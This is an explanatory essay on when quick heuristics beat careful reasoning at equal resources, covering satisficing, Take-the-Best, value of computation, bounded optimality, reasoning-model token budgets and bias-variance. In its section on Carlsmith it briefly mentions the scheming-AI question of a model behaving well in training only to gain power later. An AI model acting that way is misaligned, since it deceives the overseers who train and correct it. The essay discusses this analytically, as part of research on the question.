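# When quick heuristics beat careful reasoning in contests between minds with equal resources

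## What the claim says and what its terms mean

Psychologists, economists and philosophers who study decisions distinguish heuristics from careful reasoning. A heuristic is a rule for deciding that takes little time and computation and that ignores part of the available information or skips comparing consequences. Careful reasoning means modelling the situation and comparing what each option would lead to, which takes more time and computation. Since the 1950s researchers have asked when each works better. The question is more precise when posed as a scored contest between two minds with the same computing power, time, data and energy, one relying on heuristics and the other on careful reasoning.

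One answer is that the winner depends on whether conditions stay stable over the period that matters. While they do, the mind using heuristics wins, because its rules suit the conditions and take little effort to apply. Once either mind can change its environment quickly, that advantage can vanish, because rules that suited the old conditions may misfire in the new ones. The claim about stable conditions is stronger, since it specifies a winner, while the claim about change is compatible with the advantage often surviving.

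### Heuristics and careful reasoning

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, the economist Herbert Simon described what complete careful reasoning requires. The chooser needs a set of options, a set of possible outcomes, a payoff V(s) for each outcome s, and the probability P_a(s) that each option a leads to each outcome s. For each option, the chooser adds up P_a(s) × V(s) over all outcomes, then picks the option with the largest total. Simon found no evidence that people do these calculations when a choice is at all complex.

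Simon's own proposal drops most of these requirements. Someone selling a house sets an acceptable price, say $15,000, and takes the first offer that reaches it, without needing probabilities or a ranking of all conceivable offers. Simon called this satisficing. It fits the later definition of a heuristic in *How (far) can rationality be naturalized?* (Gigerenzer and Sturm, 2011) as a strategy that ignores some information and minimises computation.

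Another well-studied heuristic, Take-the-Best, is used to judge which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two cities has more inhabitants. It has a rule for searching (look at the most reliable cue first, perhaps whether the city has a top football club), a rule for stopping (stop at the first cue on which the cities differ and ignore the rest) and a rule for deciding (pick the city that cue favours).

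In practice, the two ways of deciding overlap. Simon estimated that sixteen moves of a chess middle game allow about 10^24 legal continuations, and found that looking only for clearly won positions could cut the lines worth examining to fewer than 100. The player still compares consequences, but a rule of thumb has chosen which ones. Heuristics can also be used deliberately. Ballplayers catch a fly ball by running so that their angle of gaze stays constant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, the airline pilots who landed on the Hudson River consciously used the same rule to work out that they could not reach a runway. Hardly any real mind uses only one of the two methods, so a "heuristic mind" is one that relies more on quick rules than its rival does.

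The difference between fitted and crude heuristics also matters for the second half of the claim. A fitted rule, such as Take-the-Best with a well-learned order of cues, has been shaped by evolution, training or practice to suit one particular environment. A crude rule suits no particular environment but does modestly well in all of them. The investor's rule 1/N, which splits money equally among N assets and ignores all past prices, is close to a crude rule. The psychologist Peter Todd argues in *Simple Inference Heuristics versus Complex Decision Machines* that simple heuristics exploit the structure of particular environments and also cope well with change, because they use only the strongest cues and strong cues tend to stay informative. If he is right, fitted rules suffer less from change than one would expect, and the second half of the claim applies to fewer cases than it seems to.

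### Three meanings of equal resources

"Equal resources" can mean that both minds have the same budget for each decision. It can also mean that they have the same lifetime budget, including everything used for learning, or the same physical assets, such as the same machine, cash or stock of food. An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of meaning matters.

Suppose two minds must each make 400 yes-or-no decisions in a market that does not change. One uses a trained rule, which uses 1 unit of computation per decision and is right 80 per cent of the time. Training the rule took 6,000 units. The other mind reasons through each decision using 20 units, and is right 90 per cent of the time. With fewer than 20 units for a decision, it can only guess, and is right half the time.

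- **Same budget per decision.** Both get 5 units per call. The rule-user makes 320 right calls and the reasoner 200.
- **Same lifetime budget.** Both get 10,000 units for everything. The rule-user spends 6,400 of them, training included, and again makes 320 right calls. The reasoner spends 8,000 and makes 360.
- **Same physical assets.** Both own a computer that performs 100 units a second, and the rule-user has finished training. If five calls arrive every second, each gets 20 units and the reasoner wins. If twenty arrive, each gets 5 and the rule-user wins.

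The lifetime result depends on how long the contest lasts. The reasoner uses up its 10,000 units after 500 calls and must guess from then on, and the rule-user is ahead from about 667 calls. Training takes a fixed number of units, so it uses fewer units per decision as the number of similar decisions grows.

This accounting question matters because the literature on heuristics mostly counts resources per decision. In benchmark tests, Take-the-Best looks up fewer than three cues on average, which makes it seem nearly effortless. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone must already have learned how reliable each cue is and put the cues in order, and the usual description of the heuristic treats that work as already done. Defenders reply that it takes less work than critics suppose, but nobody knows exactly how much. The question is even odder for inherited rules.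 Honey bees and flowers arrive at stable strategies towards each other without foresight, and the learning happened through natural selection over a great many generations of bees.

The definition that gives the heuristic mind the fewest free gifts is the same total budget of computation, time, data and energy, with learning counted wherever someone can estimate it. Energy belongs on the list because computation is a physical process: by Landauer's principle, erasing a single bit of information releases some minimum amount of heat. Data belongs there because it can decide the winner by itself. Gigerenzer and Sturm report a comparison of 1/N with fourteen optimising investment methods, which had ten years of market data to learn from. None of them consistently earned better returns than the simple rule. With 50 assets, the best-known of these methods would need 500 years of data before it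 pulled ahead. (The reason lies in bias and variance, the error that comes from a rule's fixed assumptions and the error that comes from its sensitivity to the sample it learned from.)

### Three kinds of contest

"Winning" also needs a careful definition. In some contests the two minds work separately and compare scores at the end, like two small investors comparing their balances after a year. Neither affects the other, so each does best by scoring as high as it can.

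In a race, two contestants want the same prize and only one can have it. For example, two buyers want the same house. One agrees to the asking price after a quick look round, while the other waits for a surveyor's report. Even an excellent report won't help the second buyer get the house if it arrives after the sale.

In a game, what each side earns depends on what the other does. When a person decides alone, free information cannot hurt on average, a result known as Good's principle after the statistician I. J. Good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the principle fails in strategic settings, and also for a lone decider whose probabilities are imprecise. For example, the owner of a sound used car may find it harder to sell at a fair price because buyers know that he knows its exact condition, and suspect the worst. So a careful reasoner can lose a game because it is well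 informed, which could not happen in a contest where each side is scored separately.

Ranking competitors by relative payoff, which is how far each finishes ahead of its rival, can give a different winner from ranking them by how much they earn. In the early 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran a tournament of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of this two-player game, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The winner was tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Tit-for-tat can never finish a match ahead of its opponent, because it never defects more often than the opponent has. It won because Axelrod added up points over all matches. If he had counted matches won, it would have scored zero.

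The horizon is the length of time over which the contest is scored. Refit time is the period of poor performance after conditions change and before behaviour suits the new ones. Conditions are stable if, within the horizon, the features of the environment that a rule relies on either do not change or change so seldom that refit time has little effect on the score. Changes can come from outside the contest, as when a central bank raises interest rates for everyone, or from a competitor, on purpose or as a side effect. The second half of the claim is about changes that a competitor causes.

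### Where the question comes from

In his 1955 paper, Simon set out to replace "economic man", the perfectly informed calculator of economic theory, with a chooser who has the knowledge and computing power of a real organism. The study of such choosers is called bounded rationality. Simon treated limits on computation as constraints on the problem, like the facts of the outside world. In his view, people satisfice because they lack the wits to maximise, so a heuristic was a feasible approximation to something better. He did not claim that satisficing beats full calculation.

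In the 1970s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky worsened the reputation of heuristics. Their research programme, heuristics and biases, collected cases in which people's quick judgements break the rules of probability. In one, a witness says that the taxi in a hit-and-run accident was blue. The witness is right 80 per cent of the time, and 15 per cent of the city's taxis are blue and the rest are green. Most people put the probability that the taxi was blue at 80 per cent. The standard calculation gives 12/29, about 41 per cent, because mistaken reports about the many green taxis outnumber correct reports about the few blue ones.

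Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues in Berlin interpreted the evidence differently. They argued for ecological rationality, the view that a decision rule is good or bad only relative to the environment in which someone uses it. The dispute peaked in 1996. In *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, Kahneman and Tversky (1996) answered Gigerenzer's earlier criticisms, arguing that he had misrepresented their position and that large biases remain even when people judge frequencies, where he had expected them to do well. In *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, Gigerenzer (1996) replied that Kahneman and Tversky judged people by needlessly narrow standards and relied on heuristics vague enough to explain anything. Some of the evidence on frequencies supported him. In a puzzle about a woman called Linda, many people judge a conjunction more probable than one of its parts. In one study, the share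 of participants who made this error fell from 77 to 27 per cent when they were asked which was more frequent.

The quarrel matters less for a contest between minds, because much of it was about what should be called "rational", and that does not affect who wins. Gigerenzer's side also made the empirical claim that a heuristic can be more accurate than a method that uses more information, as well as taking less effort. On this view, what Simon had treated as an approximation could win. Gigerenzer and Sturm limit the claim by saying that no strategy is superior in all worlds.

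The question had reached people who think about artificial minds by December 2009, when a LessWrong forum post, *Fundamentally Flawed, or Fast and Frugal?*, presented Gigerenzer's work to readers who mostly knew heuristics as a source of error. The post described a 1996 simulation in which Take-the-Best picked the larger of two cities 65.8 per cent of the time, matching the best of five rival methods. The discussion below the post outlined both halves of the claim. One commenter distinguished accuracy for given data, where ideal probabilistic reasoning is unbeatable by definition, from accuracy for given data and processing power, where it may not be. Others pointed out that evolution had tuned human heuristics for environments that have since changed.

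A later post, *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, brought the question into agent foundations, the theoretical study of what goal-directed minds are and how they could work. It describes hypothetical minds with social, spatial and scientific abilities, and supposes that mixes of (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) take equal effort to build. If a mind's power is the product of its abilities, these come to 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so the most specialised mind is the most powerful. The numbers are stipulated, so they show only that such a result is possible. Wei Dai, a commenter, thought that history suggested the opposite, because evolution never produced species specialised for chemical engineering or programming, and general-purpose humans learned to do that work. Specialising is different from using heuristics, but both trade flexibility for a better fit to particular conditions.

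### Carlsmith's argument

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the most direct statement of the first half of the claim in his report *Scheming AIs*. Carlsmith asks whether an AI might behave well in training only to gain power later, which depends partly on how the AI makes decisions. He calls behaviour "sphex-ish", after a wasp with rigid routines, if it looks goal-directed but relies on brittle heuristics that stop serving the goal when the inputs change slightly. He describes the contrast with careful reasoning as "a spectrum rather than a binary" and puts humans somewhere in the middle. People can reason through an unfamiliar task, often with decent results on the first attempt. They also reach for cookies without deciding to, make trades on gut feeling, and follow "honesty is the best policy" without checking each time whether honesty benefits them.

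Carlsmith argues that the need to adapt to many kinds of environment favours explicit reasoning about means and ends, while the need to perform quickly and efficiently within a particular range of environments plausibly favours local heuristics. For example, a trader who has absorbed the right rules of thumb and tastes for the bond market will often do better than one who has to reason explicitly about every trade, although the same instincts would work badly in another market, such as crypto. Carlsmith concludes that minds with bounded resources, exposed to a limited diversity of environments, will not always gain by becoming less sphex-ish. He takes that description to cover every mind relevant to his report, including very advanced AIs.

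Carlsmith's argument is short and rests on plausibility rather than data, and he credits the underlying point to an unpublished contest entry. His conclusion is also weaker than the claim that heuristics win, since "will not always gain" allows for many cases in which more reasoning helps. The comparison leaves out the bond trader's years of practice. Instincts use almost no resources on each trade, but over a lifetime they save resources only if the trader makes enough trades to make up for those years.

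Carlsmith writes about a range of environments, while the claim is about change over time. The difference is small, because a bond market that starts to behave like crypto affects a trader in the same way as a move to the crypto desk. He does not consider a rival who causes the change. He does note that people have a general ability to reason as well as their habits, so a real trader in an unfamiliar market can stop trusting instinct and start reasoning. How much the second half of the claim threatens such a trader depends on how soon the trader notices the change and how much they lose before then.

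## What thinking costs when budgets are equal

The simplest reason for a heuristic to win is that thinking uses time, energy or computing power, which is sometimes worth more than the resulting improvement in the decision. Carlsmith's bond trader, for example, does better on instinct partly because prices move while the trader works through a trade.

### The value of computation

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald put this comparison into a formula in 1991. As *Learning to select computations* (2017) restates it, a mind with beliefs b that is considering a computation c should work out

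VOC(c, b) = expected improvement in the decision − cost of the computation

where VOC stands for value of computation. Both terms cover c itself and whatever further computation it would be best to do afterwards. The mind should keep thinking as long as some computation has a positive value, and act once none has. Counting the later steps matters because a single step can be useless alone. A chess player who looks one move ahead may see only that a sacrifice loses the queen, and may need to look three moves ahead to see that it forces checkmate.

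The idea grew out of work on the value of information. According to *Selecting Computations* (2014), by Nicholas Hay, Russell, Tolpin and Shimony, Howard published a theory of this value in 1966, and Matheson noted in 1968 that choosing what to compute is also a decision about what information to acquire. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, by Russell and Subramanian, credits I. J. Good with proposing "type II" rationality in 1971, which maximises expected utility after allowing for the resources used in deliberating.

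In an example with invented numbers, a mind must choose between options, and a correct choice earns a prize that starts at 100 and shrinks every second. An immediate guess is right 70 per cent of the time. One second of thought raises this to 80 per cent, five seconds to 88 and twenty seconds to 95. The expected value is the chance of being right multiplied by what remains of the prize.

| Thinking time | Chance of being right | Expected value if the prize loses 2 a second | Expected value if it loses 10 a second |
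|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70 | 70 |
| 1 second | 80% | 78.4 | 72 |
| 5 seconds | 88% | 79.2 | 44 |
| 20 seconds | 95% | 57 | 0 |

When the prize shrinks by 2 a second, the first second of thought adds 10 to the expected value through better accuracy and subtracts 1.6 through the smaller prize. The next four seconds add 7.84 and subtract 7.04, a net gain of only 0.8. The last fifteen add 6.3 and subtract 28.5. A mind that always guesses therefore beats one that always thinks for twenty seconds, with an expected value of 70 against 57, but loses to one that stops after five seconds.

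The faster the prize decays, the earlier the reasoner should stop. Twenty seconds of thinking is best if the prize loses less than about 0.5 a second, five seconds up to about 2.2, and one second up to 12.5. Above that, the guess is best. So the time spent thinking favours the heuristic only when the prize decays fast or the reasoner doesn't know when to stop.

Deciding when to stop thinking also takes computation. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that finding the best possible sequence of computations is intractable. Rough estimates can still help. Hay and others built planners that choose each computation for its immediate benefit alone, and these outperformed planners that did not weigh their computations at all.

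The example also assumes that more thought always makes the answer more accurate. In *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) treats this trade-off between accuracy and effort as only one of several reasons for using heuristics. He compares thinking to travel. Walking from Oxford to London may be irrational even for someone who could do it, because the train would save time and energy. He adds that simple rules are sometimes more accurate than complex ones, which would favour them even if thinking took no time or effort.

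### Judging programs instead of decisions

Russell and Wefald's formula evaluates one computation at a time. In 1995 Russell and Subramanian argued for evaluating the whole program a machine runs. They were dissatisfied with the existing standards. Perfect rationality requires an agent to always take the best action at once, which is impossible in any non-trivial environment because computation takes time. A weaker standard requires only that the agent eventually find what would have been the best action when it started, so a chess program can meet it and still take 10^50 times too long. Good's standard requires the best deliberation before each decision, but working out which deliberation is best may be harder than the original problem.

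Their alternative is bounded optimality. Take a machine M, the set of all programs that M can run, and an environment E. The bounded-optimal program is the one that earns the highest expected utility when it runs on M in E:

best program = the l in L_M that maximises V(l, M, E)

Here L_M is the set of programs and V is the expected utility. V doesn't need a separate penalty for thinking time, because in this set-up the program produces an action at every instant, which may be to do nothing yet. If the prize shrinks while a program is still calculating, the delay itself lowers the program's utility.

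This differs from judging single decisions when a machine faces a mixture of problems. Suppose half of the prizes in the example lose 2 a second and half lose 10, and they look alike at first. Thinking for one second every time earns 75.2 on average. Giving five seconds to the slow prizes and one second to the fast ones would earn 75.6, but the machine must first find out which kind it faces. If that check takes more than about 0.08 seconds, the delay loses more than the extra thinking gains, and the program that treats all prizes alike wins. An observer who looked only at a slow prize would say the program had stopped thinking too early, although no available program does better overall.

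Under bounded optimality, whether heuristics or careful reasoning works better depends on the machine and its environment. The best program for a small machine with tight deadlines may be a list of rules, while a faster machine in the same environment may do better with a search. Russell and Subramanian also cite a case in which limits help both players. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds, two players with unlimited computation defect in every round if they play equilibrium strategies. Neyman proved that a mostly cooperative equilibrium exists if both players are simple machines with few enough internal states relative to the number of rounds. Since both players earn more when they cooperate than when they defect, giving both more memory can leave them worse off.

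For a contest with equal resources, the definition leaves out something that the usual description of Take-the-Best also omits, the resources used to find the program. A rule that takes a millisecond to apply can be bounded-optimal even if a designer used a year of computing time to discover it.

### Stored and fresh computation

A learned rule stores the results of earlier computation. A child who knows that seven eights are fifty-six doesn't need to add eight seven times, because someone did the adding before and the child spent time memorising the answer. Russell and Wefald called the general process compilation. Furcy (1999) reports, in a summary of their book *Do the Right Thing*, that they stressed its importance. A compiled agent can make the same decisions faster.

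In the example of the shrinking prize, suppose practice produces a rule that immediately gives the answer five seconds of thought would give. The rule is worth 88 per prize, 8.8 more than thinking for five seconds when the prize loses 2 a second. If the practice used resources worth 880, the rule must be used on 100 similar prizes to make up for them.

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Andy Jones (2021) measured this kind of tradeoff in Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. He trained many versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself and searches through possible moves before each turn. He found that training and search could replace each other. With about ten times more computation in training, a program could play equally well with about fifteen times less search.

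This rate favours extra training only if the player uses what it has learned often enough. Suppose, with invented figures, that training took 1 million units of computation and each move takes 1,500 units of search. Raising training to 10 million cuts the search to 100 units a move, so the savings match the extra 9 million after about 6,400 moves. Raising it again to 100 million saves only another 93 units a move, so the savings take nearly a million moves to match the extra 90 million. Each further step towards a pure rule requires far more moves of the same game to make up for the added training.

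Jones had expected the same improvement to take much less computation during play than in training, so he was surprised by how easily one could replace the other. He attributed his original intuition to the fact that search only has to handle the position on the board, while training has to prepare for every position that might arise. This is a real disadvantage of training, because some of the preparation goes into positions that never come up. Hex is an unusually clean test, because its rules never change and the program can practise on exactly the game it will later play.

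Professional chess offers a rougher comparison in people. Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020), in *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality*, studied more than 100,000 moves from about 2,000 tournament games played between 2014 and 2017. For each position, they computed the move of an engine about as strong as the players, then scored that move and the player's with a much stronger engine. When players moved faster, they departed from the comparable engine's choice more often, and their moves were better relative to that engine's. The researchers took this as a sign of intuition and experience, which would be stored computation in the sense used here.

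The result doesn't show that the players would have done better by hurrying, because they chose how long to think and may have moved quickly where they already knew a good answer. In the same data, players performed worse when they had less time left on the clock. The comparison also doesn't count the many years of study behind a professional's intuition as time spent on the quick moves.

### Long and short reasoning at equal budgets

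Language models now allow a more controlled test. They produce text in small pieces called tokens, and each token takes a round of computation, so the number of tokens is a fair measure of how much computation a given model uses for an answer. A reasoning model writes out long working before it answers, often trying an approach, checking it and going back. Researchers can make the same model skip the long working. Both ways of answering then use the same trained network, so the computation used in training is the same for both.

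In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B skip its working by filling that space with a sentence stating that the thinking was finished, then letting the model continue from there. To equalise budgets, they cut the model off at a set number of tokens and made it give a final answer immediately. They used seven sets of problems in competition mathematics, programming and formal proof to compare the model's performance with and without the working.

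On problems from a 2023 American mathematics competition, short answers scored 51.3 per cent with a budget of 700 tokens, and long reasoning scored 28.9 per cent. Short answers generally did better below about 3,000 tokens. At around 3,500 tokens, long reasoning did better when the model had one attempt at each problem. Short answers did better again when a problem counted as solved if any of several attempts was right. In formal proof, short answers did as well as long ones with less than a third of the tokens.

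The exception was LiveCodeBench, a set of coding problems, where long reasoning did better even with small budgets when each problem got a single attempt. Ma and colleagues suggest this is because skipping the reasoning saved few tokens there.

A model can also make several short attempts in parallel. On one set of olympiad problems, choosing the model's most confident answer from such attempts scored 55.79 per cent, against 54.1 for a single unrestricted run of long reasoning, and was nine times faster. This saved time but not necessarily computation, because every parallel attempt uses its own tokens. In formal proof, the short attempts also used a quarter as many tokens in total. But a separate program checked each proof and picked out the correct one, and a contest with equal resources would have to give both sides that checker.

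*The Coupling Tax* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) found a larger gap when it compared the built-in thinking and non-thinking modes of Qwen models under the same token limits. The comparison used GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH-500, a set of harder competition problems.

| Model and test | Token limit | Short answers | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 256 | 87.5% | 18.0% |
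| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 512 | 93.1% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 2,048 | 68.4% | 54.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, GSM8K | 4,096 | 98.0% | 87.5% |

Most of the gap comes from unfinished work. With a limit of 256 tokens, 98.6 per cent of the long attempts ran into the limit before they reached an answer. Nie and colleagues describe the accuracy of long reasoning as

accuracy = F × A + (1 − F) × B

where F is the share of attempts that finish, A is the accuracy of finished attempts and B is the accuracy of unfinished ones. At 512 tokens, F was 37.4 per cent, A was 99.0 and B was 31.8, which gives the observed 56.9. Holding A and B fixed, about 91 per cent of attempts would have to finish before long reasoning caught up with short answers. The larger model did worse under tight limits because it wrote longer working.

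These figures are weak evidence that reasoning is a poor method, because the model that reasoned at length did not plan for its limit, as a careful reasoner with a known deadline would. However, the 99 per cent accuracy of finished attempts overstates how accurate reasoning is, since easy problems probably need less working and finish first. Ma and colleagues' test is fairer in this respect because they forced an answer at the limit, and short answers still won when budgets were small.

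Long reasoning wins once the budget is large enough for the task. The *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) reports that a model answering university-level questions about images scored 68.9 per cent without thinking. With thinking, it scored 61.6 per cent at 1,024 tokens, 67.7 at about 2,000, 72.3 at about 4,000 and 76.0 at about 16,000. The last doubling, from 8,000 to 16,000, added less than one point. In Nie and colleagues' tests on other kinds of reasoning, long reasoning caught up at about 512 tokens on logical expressions, but had not done so by 2,048 on questions about what caused an event.

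Some long reasoning is also padding. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) discouraged a small model from writing words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", which often start another round of checking. Responses became about 1,000 tokens shorter, and accuracy hardly fell at any level of difficulty. By Russell and Wefald's formula, those extra rounds had a value of computation near or below zero. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the formula to language models, weighing the expected benefit of each piece of reasoning against the time or energy it uses.

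The short mode is only a partial stand-in for a heuristic, because the model still writes out a solution in steps. Its performance also depends heavily on training on long reasoning. When Ma and colleagues tried a related model without that training, it did far worse than the short mode on formal proof, programming and some of the competition mathematics, though it closed the gap on the other mathematics problems. So short answers seem to do better at small budgets partly because the network has stored the results of a lot of earlier reasoning. The tests used fairly small open models, and the budgets at which long reasoning does better may differ for the leading systems of 2026.

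### Whether training produces heuristics or search

All these comparisons start with a trained model. A related dispute is whether training with a fixed computation budget per decision produces a bundle of heuristics or a program that searches through options internally.

The influential paper *Risks from Learned Optimization* gave a reason to expect search. Training tends to favour compact programs, and a search procedure with a simple goal can be more compact than a list of responses to every situation. In August 2022 Ivan Vendrov objected, in the forum post *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, that this argument is about the length of a program, not how much computation it needs. The shortest program for sorting a list, for example, probably shuffles the items at random until they are in order, which would take far too long on all but very short lists.

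Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, adjusts the numbers inside a network whose size and running time are already fixed. Vendrov gives the example of a network with at most 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Searching by evaluating many candidate actions would use computation and memory that could have gone into better heuristics. He therefore expects search to be much less common in trained networks than many people had assumed.

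He allows for exceptions. In a maze that changes at random each time, a heuristic has few regularities to exploit, so search may be worth the computation. Evolution may also differ from gradient descent, because a genome's limited room for instructions favours compact ones. His argument doesn't exclude other goal-directed mechanisms, such as a thermostat that compares the current temperature with a target.

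John Wentworth replied the same month in *What's General-Purpose Search*. He thought Vendrov pictured search too narrowly. He defined general-purpose search as anything that takes a problem from a wide class and returns a plan that solves it, and he argued that efficient versions rarely list whole plans and compare them. Someone planning a grocery trip first looks for a free hour, because time is scarce, and then picks whichever shop is near the day's other appointments. Settling on the hour first rules out most possible plans before the person considers any in detail.

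This method works because there are general ways to produce new heuristics. One is to drop most of the constraints on a problem, solve the easier version and use its solution as a guide. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives a straight line to the exit, and the length of that line helps decide which passage to try first. Wentworth adds that a search procedure can call itself to solve subproblems. A route from Los Angeles to Seattle can be split at Sacramento, and the same procedure can find both parts. A compact procedure that can solve many subproblems takes less space than a separate rule for each. He also expects such programs to store answers to subproblems that come up often.

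Part of the disagreement is about the meaning of "search". Vendrov said in the comments that search is a matter of degree, and that people who consider a few dozen possibilities and otherwise rely on abstractions and analogies are "not very search-like". Wentworth would count the same people as good general-purpose searchers. Both expect minds to rely heavily on heuristics.

The remaining disagreement is about which resource is scarce. Vendrov's argument is strongest when computation per decision is limited and the network has plenty of room to store rules. Wentworth's is strongest when problems are so varied that storing a rule for each would take too much room, or when many of them occur only once. His opening example is a colleague whose tasks included finding housing for thirteen people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. Training a separate rule for each of those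 jobs would take more work than it saved.

Neither post reports an experiment, so the dispute depends on how strongly training favours compactness in practice. Reasoning models complicate Vendrov's conclusion without refuting it. His fixed budget applies to a single pass through the network, but a model that writes out its working makes one pass per token and can spread a search over thousands of them. Ma and colleagues describe this working as a search with reflection and backtracking. In their results, short answers won at small budgets, which fits Vendrov's point about the compute that search uses, but search was worth the extra compute at larger budgets.

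## Why ignoring information can give better results

A heuristic can win even when thinking takes no time or energy. A careful reasoner has to build a model of the situation from data, which are often scarce. More thinking can't supply more observations, and a model that fits a small sample closely also fits its random noise. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, use the term "less-is-more effect" for cases in which extra information or computation lowers accuracy even though it takes no extra time or effort.

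### Bias, variance and noise

Suppose a mind learns from a sample to predict some quantity, such as the temperature on a given day. Its error is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome. On average, over all the samples of that size it might have drawn,

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the difference between the truth and the method's average prediction across those samples. Variance measures how much the prediction changes from one sample to another. Noise is randomness in the outcome itself, which no method can predict. A rule that predicts 10 degrees every day has no variance, because no sample can alter it, but in most climates it has a large bias. A very flexible model may have no bias, meaning that its errors cancel out across samples, but a mind with only one sample has no other errors to cancel out the one it makes.

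Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate this with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They took random samples of 30 observations and fitted polynomials, which are curves that can bend more often as their degree rises. Higher-degree curves fit the sample more closely, but a curve of degree 4 best predicted new observations. They then invented a climate whose true pattern was a curve of degree 3. With 30 noisy observations, a degree-2 curve made better predictions than a degree-10 curve, even though only the degree-10 curve, of the two, could match the true pattern.

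In an example with invented numbers, a simple rule has a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 1, so its error is 5 regardless of the number of observations. A flexible model has no bias and a variance of 60/n after n observations. Noise is the same for both, so it can be left out.

| Observations (n) | Error of the simple rule | Error of the flexible model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 20 |
| 6 | 5 | 10 |
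| 12 | 5 | 5 |
| 30 | 5 | 2 |
| 60 | 5 | 1 |

The simple rule is better until n reaches 12, after which the flexible model is better. A faster computer doesn't change this crossing point, because n counts observations, not calculations. The crossing point comes later if the problem is harder or the rule is better. If the flexible model's variance were 120/n, it would need 24 observations to catch up. If instead the rule's squared bias were 1, the rule's error would be 2, and the flexible model would need 30 observations. Changing conditions can also keep n small by making old observations useless.

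### Take-the-Best against regression

Take-the-Best, the heuristic for judging which of two things scores higher on some measure, ranks its cues by validity:

validity of a cue = correct inferences using the cue ÷ all inferences the cue allows

A cue allows an inference only if it discriminates, meaning that one of the two things has the feature and the other lacks it. Gigerenzer's group first tested the heuristic in 1996, on the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. When only one city in a pair had a football team in the top league, that city was larger 87 per cent of the time, so the cue had a validity of 87 per cent.

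For an imaginary pair of cities, A and B, the heuristic works as follows.

1. **Search.** It starts with the most valid cue, whether a city is the national capital (100 per cent). Neither is, so it moves on to whether a city has been an exposition site (91 per cent). Both have, so it tries the football team (87 per cent). A has one and B does not.
2. **Stop.** The football cue discriminates, so the search ends.
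3. **Decide.** A has the team, so the heuristic picks A as the larger city.

B may be a state capital with a university and a stop on the intercity railway, while A has none of these. Take-the-Best ignores these differences. Multiple regression, the standard statistical method for such problems, uses every cue. It weights the cues to best fit the known cases, allowing for overlap between cues, and adds up the weighted cues for each city. B's three lesser advantages might then outweigh A's football team.

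In the 1996 test, Take-the-Best scored 65.8 per cent and regression 65.7, averaged over simulated people with different amounts of knowledge about the cities. When these people knew every cue for the cities they recognised, regression led by 69.4 per cent to 69.1. But the researchers had set regression's weights using the actual populations of all the cities, an advantage no other method had. The test was therefore weak evidence of how well regression would predict the sizes of new cities.

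Cross-validation, which fits each method to part of the data and tests it on the rest, is a fairer test of prediction. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that the group did this with 20 data sets, on questions such as which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. Regression fitted the known cases best, but on new cases it did worse on average than both Take-the-Best and tallying, which counts the cues favouring each option and gives them equal weight. Take-the-Best looked up 2.4 cues on average, and the other two methods looked up 7.7. Before seeing the results, experienced decision theorists had guessed that Take-the-Best would do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

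In 2003 Chater and colleagues compared Take-the-Best on the city problem with methods more powerful than regression: a neural network, two methods that judge a new case by its resemblance to old ones, and a program that learns decision trees. Take-the-Best matched or beat them all when the methods learned from up to 40 per cent of the cities, and fell behind when they learned from more. Brighton objected in 2006 that this test included the cities the methods had learned from, which rewards memorising. When he tested only on unseen cities, Take-the-Best was ahead at every sample size.

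More data can still help the more complex method. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, reanalysed one of the 20 data sets, on house prices. Take-the-Best predicted better than regression after 20 training comparisons and worse after 100, as we would expect from the arithmetic of bias and variance.

Gigerenzer and Brighton attribute Take-the-Best's success to its ignoring the overlap between cues. They compared it with a "greedy" version that orders the cues by how useful each one still is after the earlier cues have failed to discriminate. The greedy version takes more computation and always fits known data at least as well. On new German cities, it did worse than ordinary Take-the-Best and about as well as the more complex methods, because each extra estimate rests on fewer cases and so varies more from sample to sample.

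In the same comparison, the greedy version predicted better in an artificial environment where the cues didn't overlap at all, even though Take-the-Best had no bias there. Take-the-Best predicted better in another environment, where every cue was as closely related to the answer as possible. In both cases, almost all of the difference came from variance. Tallying tends to do well when the cues overlap, when together they explain no more than half of the variation in the outcome, and when there are at most ten known cases for each cue.

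### Dividing money equally

Investors face the same problem with more at stake. In 1952 Harry Markowitz showed how to calculate the best mix of assets from their average returns, how much each return varies, and how the returns move together. This requires 350 estimates for 25 assets and 1,325 for 50. The 1/N rule splits the money equally among the assets and needs no estimates.

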